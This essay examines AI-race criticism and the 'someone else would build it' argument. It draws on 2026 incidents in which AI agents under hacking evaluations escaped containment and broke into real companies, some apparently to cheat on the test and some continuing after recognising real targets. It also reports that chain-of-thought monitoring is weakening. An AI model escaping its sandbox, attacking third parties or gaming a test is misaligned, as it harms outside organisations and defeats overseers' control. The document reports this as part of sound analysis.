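# Criticising one AI company or the whole industry: what each does in debates about the AI race

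## What is the difference between criticising one AI company and criticising the industry?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people who think these companies take too many risks can criticise one of them or the whole industry. Single-company criticism is the claim that one named developer acts wrongly or falls below a standard. Industry-wide criticism is the claim that all the leading developers fall below a standard, or that competition between them causes the failure. The choice matters because a company criticised alone can reply with the "someone else" argument, which is that if it stopped, others would build the technology anyway and less safely.

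Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook and makes Muse and Llama. Chinese developers compete with them, largely through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### One incident, two readings

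In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) had broken into its systems. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. Several OpenAI models, including a research prototype it never meant to release, had been taking a test of hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards off. They left the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. The models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

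The Hugging Face breach can easily be told as a story about OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, first told it that way. "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," he said in a statement that Fatimah (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, described what the company still had not disclosed. By then, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the breach. Criticism of what OpenAI did, knew or told the public would be fair even if no other AI company existed.

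Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it is a mistake to criticise only the company involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that people can easily dismiss the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which he abbreviates to OAI-HF, as one company's failure. But he writes that similar things had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". The incident did little damage, and he worries more about what a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do in six to twelve months. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had drawn a similar lesson in OpenAI's announcement: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

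Neither man is neutral. Delangue's company depends on sharing models openly, which is the remedy he recommends, and Amodei wants governments to hold his competitors to measures Anthropic has adopted. Their interpretation therefore needs support from what happened at the other companies.

### What the other developers disclosed

Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found six runs in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of outside organisations, and these runs affected three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April. Anthropic had not noticed them at the time, and neither had Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, or the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the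 time it published. The models were doing a hacking exercise against fictional targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Meta followed on 5 August. One of its models had broken into another company during a test that Irregular ran, and a spokesperson for the firm said the cause was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google was last, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May through the same fault, also during a test by Irregular (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

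Governments can make the mistake too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British state, found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts in late July, according to figures Willison (2026) quotes from its technical paper. The institute knew of no resulting harm. It asked readers to interpret the episode "with caution and nuance", explaining that it was partly responsible because of how it had designed the test.

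In the summer, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* said, "Two lab disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern." By late September the count had risen to four developers, but the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google trace back to a faulty set-up by one supplier, Irregular. The number of independent containment failures is therefore closer to two, one at OpenAI and one at Irregular.

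On the other hand, three of the world's richest and most technically able companies relied on the same contractor, and nobody noticed the fault for months. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic conceded that it would have helped to check the connections beforehand and watch the tests as they ran, and it promised to fix the problem "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The contractor's error also explains only how the models got online, not why some kept attacking after finding signs that their targets were real.

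Anthropic's July announcement shows how a company can hold both readings at once. It urged other developers to search their own records, as an industry-wide reading would suggest, but it also said its own case was "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's. Anthropic had found the incidents through its own review, its models had used access that was already open while OpenAI's had broken out, and its newest model had stopped when it understood where it was. These differences are real, and Amodei still called the other companies' incidents less severe in September. A company also has a commercial reason to point out such differences, because one company's scandal can damage its competitors' reputations. A competitor can limit this damage, known as spillover, by explaining why the scandal doesn't apply to it.

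### Why the companies describe themselves as racing

An AI race is competition in which each developer fears that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a rival. The rivalry is both commercial and national. In September, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in steep competition while both prepared to sell shares to the public. American developers and policymakers also fear that China will take the lead if they slow down. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They say that no developer can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both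 do better by cooperating, yet each gains by refusing, whatever the other does.

A petition like this can turn private doubts into common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the doubts, knows that the others know, and so on. An engineer at Google who would like to go slower learns that engineers at OpenAI would too, and that those engineers now know the same about engineers at Google.

The signatories want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has long hoped that competition itself would help. Its phrase "race to the top" means competition in which good safety practice at one company pushes rivals to match it. Amodei contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which commercial incentives make the risks worse. Both kinds of race depend on developers watching each other closely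 and responding, so the word "race" alone does not indicate whether competition improves safety or makes the risks worse.

### Three meanings of "the industry is failing"

People who say the industry is failing may mean that every company falls below the same standard, that competition would push any company below it, or that nobody yet has a solution. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so a critic who treats them as one claim may offer evidence for one and a remedy for another.

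**Every company falls below the same standard.** To support this claim, a critic needs a standard stated in advance and a record for each company. One usable standard is that a model practising hacking should be kept away from real targets, and four frontier developers have now reported failing it. A single developer that met it would refute the claim in its strict form. But a developer's silence is poor evidence that it met the standard. Anthropic learned of its incidents only by searching for them, and Google's became public after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, though Irregular says it had told the relevant developers in late July.

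The natural remedy is a common rule and someone to check that companies follow it. Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators do the checking. These are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's work, and Anthropic has promised to admit them whatever its rivals do. Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have also proposed a general rule, the AI Kill Switch Act. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Lieu justifying it by OpenAI's incident and by what he regards as insufficient guardrails on two Anthropic models. Even without a law, any developer could start meeting the standard now, so this kind of industry-wide criticism is a set of criticisms of individual companies, each of which can answer for itself.

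**Competition would push any company below the standard.** A list of failures, however long, cannot establish this causal claim, because companies can fail in the same way for other reasons, such as hiring the same contractor. Better evidence would be a safety test that a developer cut short because a rival was about to release a model, or a careful developer that fell behind its rivals and then lowered its standards. It would also help to know whether lapses are rarer where competition is weaker.

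Most of the evidence in the 2026 debate is testimony, including the petition and a statement by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned in September, Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Insiders are well placed to know this, but the claim also suits their employers, because a company looks less guilty if competition forced it to race than if it chose to.

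Some events after the break-ins are hard to reconcile with the claim. OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and Altman said the incident forced a pause in model training. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records. So despite competition, both companies took precautions that slowed their work, at least for a while and with the public watching. If the claim still holds in the longer run, replacing one company's managers would change little, because their successors would face the same rivals. A remedy would then have to reach several companies at once, through regulation or conditional commitments, in which each company promises to act if named others do the same.

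To support the claim that **nobody yet has a solution**, a critic has to show that the best known methods fail even when people use them carefully. The incidents that began with an open internet connection are weak evidence for this, because they resulted from carelessness and don't show whether careful developers would also have failed. OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence, because the company had built an isolated environment and the models found a way out. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, concluded that developers can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained, and cited researchers who think that better security alone will not prevent a repeat.

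The harder part may lie in the models. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that OpenAI's agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On his account it cheated, which makes the problem one of alignment, or getting a model to do what people intend and not merely what they literally asked for. The evidence from the Claude incidents is mixed. The oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached a real company and kept going. The second suspected this but convinced itself otherwise, while the newest worked it out and stopped. Anthropic took "cautious optimism" from this but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

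If nobody has a solution, the remedy is research and the time to do it. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. It makes little sense to fault a particular company for lacking a method that nobody has, but critics can still fault its decision to go ahead without one. OpenAI's published policy, for example, is to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked OpenAI in July whether the model in the Hugging Face incident had reached that level, and OpenAI did not respond (*A big week for AI denialism*).

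## How does the argument that someone else would build AI less safely work?

A company can admit that its technology might cause a catastrophe and still say that it ought to keep building it. The "someone else" argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other developers will build very powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. The developers who would take its place are less careful.
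3. The company adds little risk of its own by taking part.
4. So the company lowers the total risk by taking part, and it should take part.

Anthropic has made the argument in writing several times this year. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, the company calls its work a "calculated bet". It reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks a company run on Anthropic's principles can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Amodei had written in September that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

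The argument has also changed what Anthropic promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, once included a promise not to train a model unless the company could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). The new version (Anthropic, 2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry.

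Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, relies on the argument more heavily than Amodei does. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he does not think medical or economic benefits currently justify such a risk. He writes that the only viable reason to try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that someone else might build it instead. Amodei thinks the benefits are enormous and that careful developers can make the risks very small, so he would have a reason to build AI even without rivals.

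### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that company A has a 30% chance of being the first to build very powerful AI, and that there is a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. Its rivals have the other 70% chance, and their risk is 30%. The total risk is then:

0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.255, or 25.5%

If A leaves and nothing else changes, one of the rivals builds the technology and the total risk is 30%. A's presence lowers that risk by 4.5 percentage points, to 25.5%. But A might also make everyone's work more dangerous, for instance by speeding up the race. Since 0.30 ÷ 0.255 is about 1.18, A does more good than harm unless its presence raises the risk at every company by more than about 18%.

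In general, if company A builds AI first with probability *p*, and the risk is *a* if A builds it and *r* if a rival does, A's benefit is a reduction in total risk of *p* × (*r* − *a*). A can therefore overstate its benefit by overestimating either its chance of winning or its lead in safety. Suppose the rivals' risk is 30% and A has a 30% chance of building first. If A's own risk is really 25%, the total risk is 28.5%, and a relative increase of about 5% in everyone's risk would cancel the benefit. The same is true if A's risk is 15% but it has only a 10% chance of building first.

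The example also assumes that the first company to succeed determines the outcome. Suppose instead that A and its rivals all build the technology, and that A's risk is independent of the rivals' risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%, so the total risk is 40.5%, compared with 30% if A had left. A careful company that has no effect on its rivals therefore increases the total risk, so the argument works only if A makes the others safer. Amodei thinks Anthropic does this. He expects other companies to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and he thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

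### Responsibility for what would happen anyway

Even if the numbers favour A, concluding that A should take part assumes that the size of the total risk decides what A ought to do. Philosophers were debating this assumption long before the AI race. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks this argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. He also finds it alarming, because it would equally excuse working as a hired killer, a job someone else will always be willing to take.

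Glover first deals with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

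Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records a student's objection that each contributor's share of a collective harm may be too small to show that anyone did wrong. That is plausible for one driver's share of the smog over Los Angeles, but much less so for the AI race, in which a handful of companies create most of the competitive pressure and each one's share is large.

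The principle of divisibility does not settle the case of the weapons scientist, because his replacement would do all the harm he would have done. Glover therefore counts the side effects. If the scientist takes the job, he gives up the chance to do something useful and makes the research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle might slightly discredit it. He would also look like a hypocrite if he took the job and campaigned against such research. But Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and few other prospects might still do more good by accepting. So the fact that someone else would do the work does not by itself excuse doing it, but Glover thinks a person who has honestly counted every side effect may sometimes accept the job.

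Anthropic is well known, so its refusal to build AI would have larger side effects than an obscure company's. Some critics believe that if it gave up a hugely valuable business for fear of causing human extinction, the public and its rivals' employees would take the danger much more seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, described two possibilities in an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay. A company that stopped might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race. He said that in uncertain cases, his decision about pausing would depend largely on which outcome he expected.

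Anthropic also claims more than the weapons scientist, who says only that his refusal would make no difference. Anthropic says that its refusal would make things worse. Its argument is closer to an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Glover discusses. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and they offer a visitor a choice: if he shoots one captive himself, the others will go free. Williams thinks it is not obvious that the visitor should accept, because his own part in the killing matters as well as the number of deaths. Glover is more sceptical about refusing, since the visitor would avoid killing anyone himself but nineteen more people would die.

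However, the visitor knows exactly how many people will die whether or not he accepts, and accepting will not lead the soldiers to take more captives. An AI company has to guess how dangerous its rivals are, and it may make them more dangerous by competing with them.

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) rejects the view that each member of a group is responsible for a fixed share of what the group does. He thinks we should compare what an act causes with what would have happened otherwise, which is the comparison Amodei wants people to make. But Parfit adds that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but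 together they killed him. On this view, a company cannot excuse its part in a catastrophe just by showing that its rivals would have caused one anyway.

Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. Critics of AI companies can still use the example of the two shooters, but they cannot claim Parfit's settled support for the principle he drew from it.

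Anthropic does not use the argument to deny responsibility. It concedes in its constitution that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Whether the bet is a good one still depends on whether the argument's premises are true.

### Would someone else build it?

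Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputes the idea that technology follows a fixed path. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or avoided over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

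Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat every pressure as irresistible and a temporary delay as worthless. In the example above, even a modest delay could matter. If A's departure gave a 15% chance that nobody built the technology, the total risk would be 0.85 × 0.30, or 25.5%, the same as if A had stayed. The total would also be 25.5% if the rivals used the extra time to cut their own risk from 30% to 25.5%.

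Most of Grace's examples of deliberate restraint involve a regulator, a whole profession or a widespread taboo, so they are better evidence that a society can hold back a technology than that one company can do so by withdrawing. The penicillin example better supports the case for a single company stopping, because a valuable idea went undeveloped for a decade while the few people who could have developed it did other things.

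Large language models may once have been in a similar position. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not commit unlimited sums to scaling up these models until after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If she is right, a few people could have delayed the technology by declining to work on it in 2019. Several American and Chinese developers now train such models, so one company's departure would cause much less delay. The claim that someone else will build the technology has become more plausible, partly because people acted on it.

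Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wants companies and governments to slow it down. He therefore accepts that people can control its pace, even if he thinks they cannot stop it. That makes it harder for a company to defend its own speed by saying the technology is coming anyway.

### Are the others less careful?

In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person knows that sprinting might break the ice but is tempted to sprint anyway, because someone less careful might do it otherwise. But almost anyone in the crowd can think this about somebody else. Every frontier developer can likewise sincerely believe that it is safer than whoever would replace it, and at least one of them must be wrong.

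The people who know most about a company's safety often have money at stake. When Carlsmith announced that he would accept Anthropic shares, a reader objected that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums if he finds that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to take the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for his and his family's security. Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares hardly affected their judgement, and that social surroundings and a secure, high-status job were much stronger sources of bias. Anthropic's staff share those sources of bias too, so the reply is not very reassuring.

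Still, when a worried company leaves, the remaining ones may be less careful. In a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, Matthew Barnett argued that AI companies appear to race because they disagree about the size of the risk, not because each would gain by cheating on the others. If so, the first company to quit out of fear will tend to be the most worried one, and its rivals will be less concerned about safety. But Barnett's explanation also means that a company that underestimates its own risk will find the "someone else" argument especially convincing.

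Anthropic, Meta and Google all missed the same fault in their contractor's tests, which came to light with the break-ins of 2026. This is a small piece of evidence that the gap between them may be narrower than Anthropic's argument requires, at least in this part of safety. Amodei points to Anthropic's longer record, and says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic has now let in embedded evaluators, which could give outsiders a better basis for comparison if other companies did the same.

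Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines the current AI landscape without Anthropic, but he adds that anyone imagining this also has to consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If many of them would be working on safety at OpenAI or Google, those companies might be more careful than they are now. In the example, the rivals' risk would then fall below 30% if A left, and A's advantage would shrink or disappear.

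### Does taking part make the race worse?

Anthropic's harshest critics say that people who wanted to make AI safe have mainly made it arrive sooner. History gives them some support, because distrust of existing AI companies led people to found new competitors. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, which Google had bought, and Amodei and his colleagues later founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI's leadership.

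Hao's account of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how a plan to gain time for safety can backfire. Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, urged the company to make its model as large as possible as quickly as possible but not to release it immediately, so that OpenAI could use its lead to make the model safe. Some of his colleagues preferred to go more gradually. OpenAI soon began selling access to GPT-3, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta wanted to do the same, but their executives largely held back until ChatGPT. GPT-3 therefore seems to have sped up OpenAI's rivals, but by less than ChatGPT did two years later.

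Anthropic's own record is more mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and set off the AI boom anyway, which strongly supports the argument that rivals will go ahead when a more cautious company waits. But Anthropic has since competed directly on what its models can do. In October 2024, it was the first major developer to offer a model that could operate a computer on a user's behalf.

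Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" here. He writes that Anthropic has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". As evidence of its good influence, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. But if rivals watch the company closely enough to copy its safety policies that quickly, they probably respond to its products just as fast.

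When a careful company lowers its safety standards because its rivals are careless, they may also take that as a reason to lower theirs further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's honesty about its constraints but warns that others may use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

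Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's existence has raised the risk at other companies, so nobody knows whether the real figure is above or below a threshold like the 18% in the example. Carlsmith judges that Anthropic's good effects outweigh its part in worsening the race, but says he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

Even if Anthropic did speed up the race by joining it, leaving now might not slow it down. Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, made a similar point about countries in reply to Sharpe. He argued that when the leader slows down alone, the gap closes, and a closer race leaves everyone less time to spend on safety when it matters most. Another commenter, Larks, answered that followers who copy the leader would slow down as well, or that a rival under less pressure might choose to pause. Shulman thought there was some truth in the point about copying but still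 expected the gap to close. The same disagreement applies to companies, and the answer depends on how much the others rely on the leader for ideas.

### Why criticism of one company invites this defence

The "someone else" argument does not work against every criticism. If critics say that Anthropic should have checked the internet connection before testing a model's hacking ability, Anthropic cannot answer them by saying that OpenAI might have done worse. Such criticism also weakens the argument, because Anthropic needs people to believe that it is more careful than its rivals.

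The argument is a reply to people who say that one company should stop building frontier AI, or slow down a great deal, but say nothing about the others. Their proposal would have that company leave while its rivals carry on, so it is natural for the company to ask whether that would be safer. The most careful companies may also be the ones that listen. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's worry that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful developers, so that reckless ones build advanced AI first.

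In the example, critics who persuade only A to leave raise the total risk from 25.5% to 30%. A can point this out while agreeing with them that a 15% risk of catastrophe is far too high.

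## What does criticism of every company do to that argument?

In the worked example, company A defends itself by pointing to its rivals, who are more dangerous and would carry on without it. Critics who accuse every frontier developer and ask all of them to slow down have already taken the rivals into account, so A needs a different answer.

### Safer than the others, but not safe enough

"We are safer than the rest" is a comparative claim. A company can make it truthfully however dangerous the industry is, as long as its rivals are worse. An absolute standard is a level of safety that every company has to reach, whatever the others do. If company A's work carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work carries 30%, A is safer than they are. But if the most anyone should accept is 1%, A fails the standard too, and its rivals' higher risk doesn't excuse it.

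In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, applied an absolute standard to every lab, including his own. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to justify scaling up its models at full speed for much longer.

His reasons are technical. Developers align models in two main ways. One is to reward good behaviour while training a model to complete tasks, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them. Developers also shape a model's character through the material it learns from, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to reach them. OpenAI looks for such failures mainly by reading the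 chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

A company could lead the industry in all of this and still fall short. But if one developer had solved these problems, the charge would not apply to it, and slowing it down with the rest might only help its less careful rivals. Pachocki knows OpenAI's test results much better than its competitors', and he has some reason to spread the blame, since OpenAI had the most serious break-in of the summer. His claim about Anthropic has support from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and said the same week that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*), but neither man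 can speak for Google or Meta.

Some researchers have become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which disputes their view, cites David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency. In January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even 5% is far above 1%, so someone can be fairly hopeful about alignment and still think every company falls short.

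Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, complain that people judge Anthropic too kindly. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that observers are "grading on a curve", rating the company well because its competitors are worse. By their account, Amodei puts the chance that AI causes a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%. In a normal industry, they think, nobody would praise the restraint of a company taking such a risk. Grading on a curve is reasonable for an engineer choosing between employers, but it can't show whether any of them is safe enough.

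A participant in an online discussion of Anthropic used one scale to judge both how the company compares with other AI companies and whether it does harm overall. This person guessed that if an average AI company scores −100 for each dollar it spends, Anthropic scores −75, where any score below zero means making the future worse. These numbers aren't based on any measurement, and the same person saw a significant chance that Anthropic was the worst company of all, because its reputation for safety might prevent good regulation.

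Still, the scale helps show when a less harmful company does any good. Suppose the scores describe the direct effect of each dollar. If Anthropic's dollar replaces a dollar an average company would have spent, the world is 25 points better off. If it comes on top of what the others spend, the world is 75 points worse off. Anthropic would break even only if three quarters of its spending replaced its rivals' spending.

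A more extreme charge would also defeat A's comparison, because A's presence helps only if A is safer than its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that any team using modern methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, A is barely safer than its rivals. With a risk of 98% for A and 100% for its rivals, A's 30% chance of building first would lower the total risk by only 0.6 percentage points. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This suggests he doesn't think that being less dangerous than the competition is always enough to justify continuing.

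### Should all of them slow down?

Industry-wide critics can also change the proposal and ask whether all the companies should slow down together. Suppose that a joint slowdown gives everyone more time for safety work, so that the risk falls to 8% if A builds the technology first and to 12% if a rival does. These numbers are again only an illustration. If A still has a 30% chance of being first, the total risk is:

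0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.108, or 10.8%

| What happens | Risk if A is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | 15% | 30% | 25.5% |
| A leaves and the rivals race | – | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone slows down | 8% | 12% | 10.8% |
| A leaves and the rivals slow down | – | 12% | 12% |

A's presence in the race lowers the total risk by 4.5 points, while the joint slowdown lowers it by 14.7. A is still right that leaving the race by itself would do harm, but its critics have not asked for that. A can't object that someone less careful would get ahead, because the less careful companies would be slowing down too.

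The rivals' improvement accounts for 12.6 of the 14.7 points gained, and A's own improvement for 2.1. So the more seriously A takes its claim that its rivals are dangerous, the more reason it has to want a slowdown that includes them.

Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, discusses a similar case, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which acting alone does harm but acting together does good. Two industrialists each own a stock of a chemical. If both release their stocks, they will reverse global warming, but if only one does, the result will be far worse than the warming. If each is determined to refuse whatever the other does, neither should release the chemical alone, yet it seems obvious that they should not both refuse. Dietz concludes that a group can have a decisive reason to act even when its members have no reason to do their parts separately. On this view, Anthropic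 could be right not to slow down by itself while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are together wrong not to slow down.

Dietz defends an idea that Parfit considered and gave up, so it remains disputed. He also argues that a member has a reason to do its part only if the others will do theirs, and that a group's reasons to do good might never change what any one member ought to do. So even if critics prove that the industry should slow down, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should slow down tomorrow. But Dietz relays a point of Parfit's that is harder for a company to answer, which is that the first industrialist was wrong not to ask the second if the second would have agreed.

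The leading companies have begun to ask for AI development to be paced. Willison lists Pachocki and Amodei among the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei published his own plan for pacing. Each of these statements makes it a little harder for any company to say that its rivals would never slow down.

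A company can cite the difficulty of slowing down alone as a reason to carry on, or as a reason for a rule that covers everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the companies wanted government-backed guidance because it was difficult to slow down alone.

Until somebody asks a company to slow down, though, it gives up little by publicly supporting a joint slowdown. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed pacing it. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself.

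### If a joint slowdown is unlikely

Comparing 14.7 points with 4.5 may overstate the case for the joint slowdown, because A is already in the race and the slowdown might never happen. If the slowdown has only a 10% chance of happening, its expected gain is about 1.5 points, less than the 4.5 from A's presence. The two would be equal if the chance were about 31%.

A can usually do both by staying in the race and promising to slow down if the others do. If they refuse, the total risk is still 25.5%, so even a small chance of agreement is worth pursuing as long as the attempt does no harm.

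A does have to choose if it is thinking of leaving in the hope that its example will persuade the others. If A leaves for good and the rivals slow down, the total risk is 12%. If they ignore it, the total is 30%. Leaving breaks even when the chance of persuading them is 25%:

0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.255, or 25.5%

This puts a rough number on Karnofsky's question of how others would react if a company stopped. It assumes there would be no joint slowdown if A stayed in the race. If the chance of a joint slowdown were 10% with A staying, leaving would have to raise it to about 33% to be worthwhile.

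The same calculation can count against staying. Suppose that a company with a good reputation for safety reassures governments, and that this cuts the chance of a joint slowdown from 40% to 10%. The expected risk would be 24% with A in the race and 22.8% without it. A would do harm by staying, even though it was safer than every rival. However, a company that campaigned effectively for regulation could instead raise the chance of a slowdown.

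### Pressure on the companies that listen

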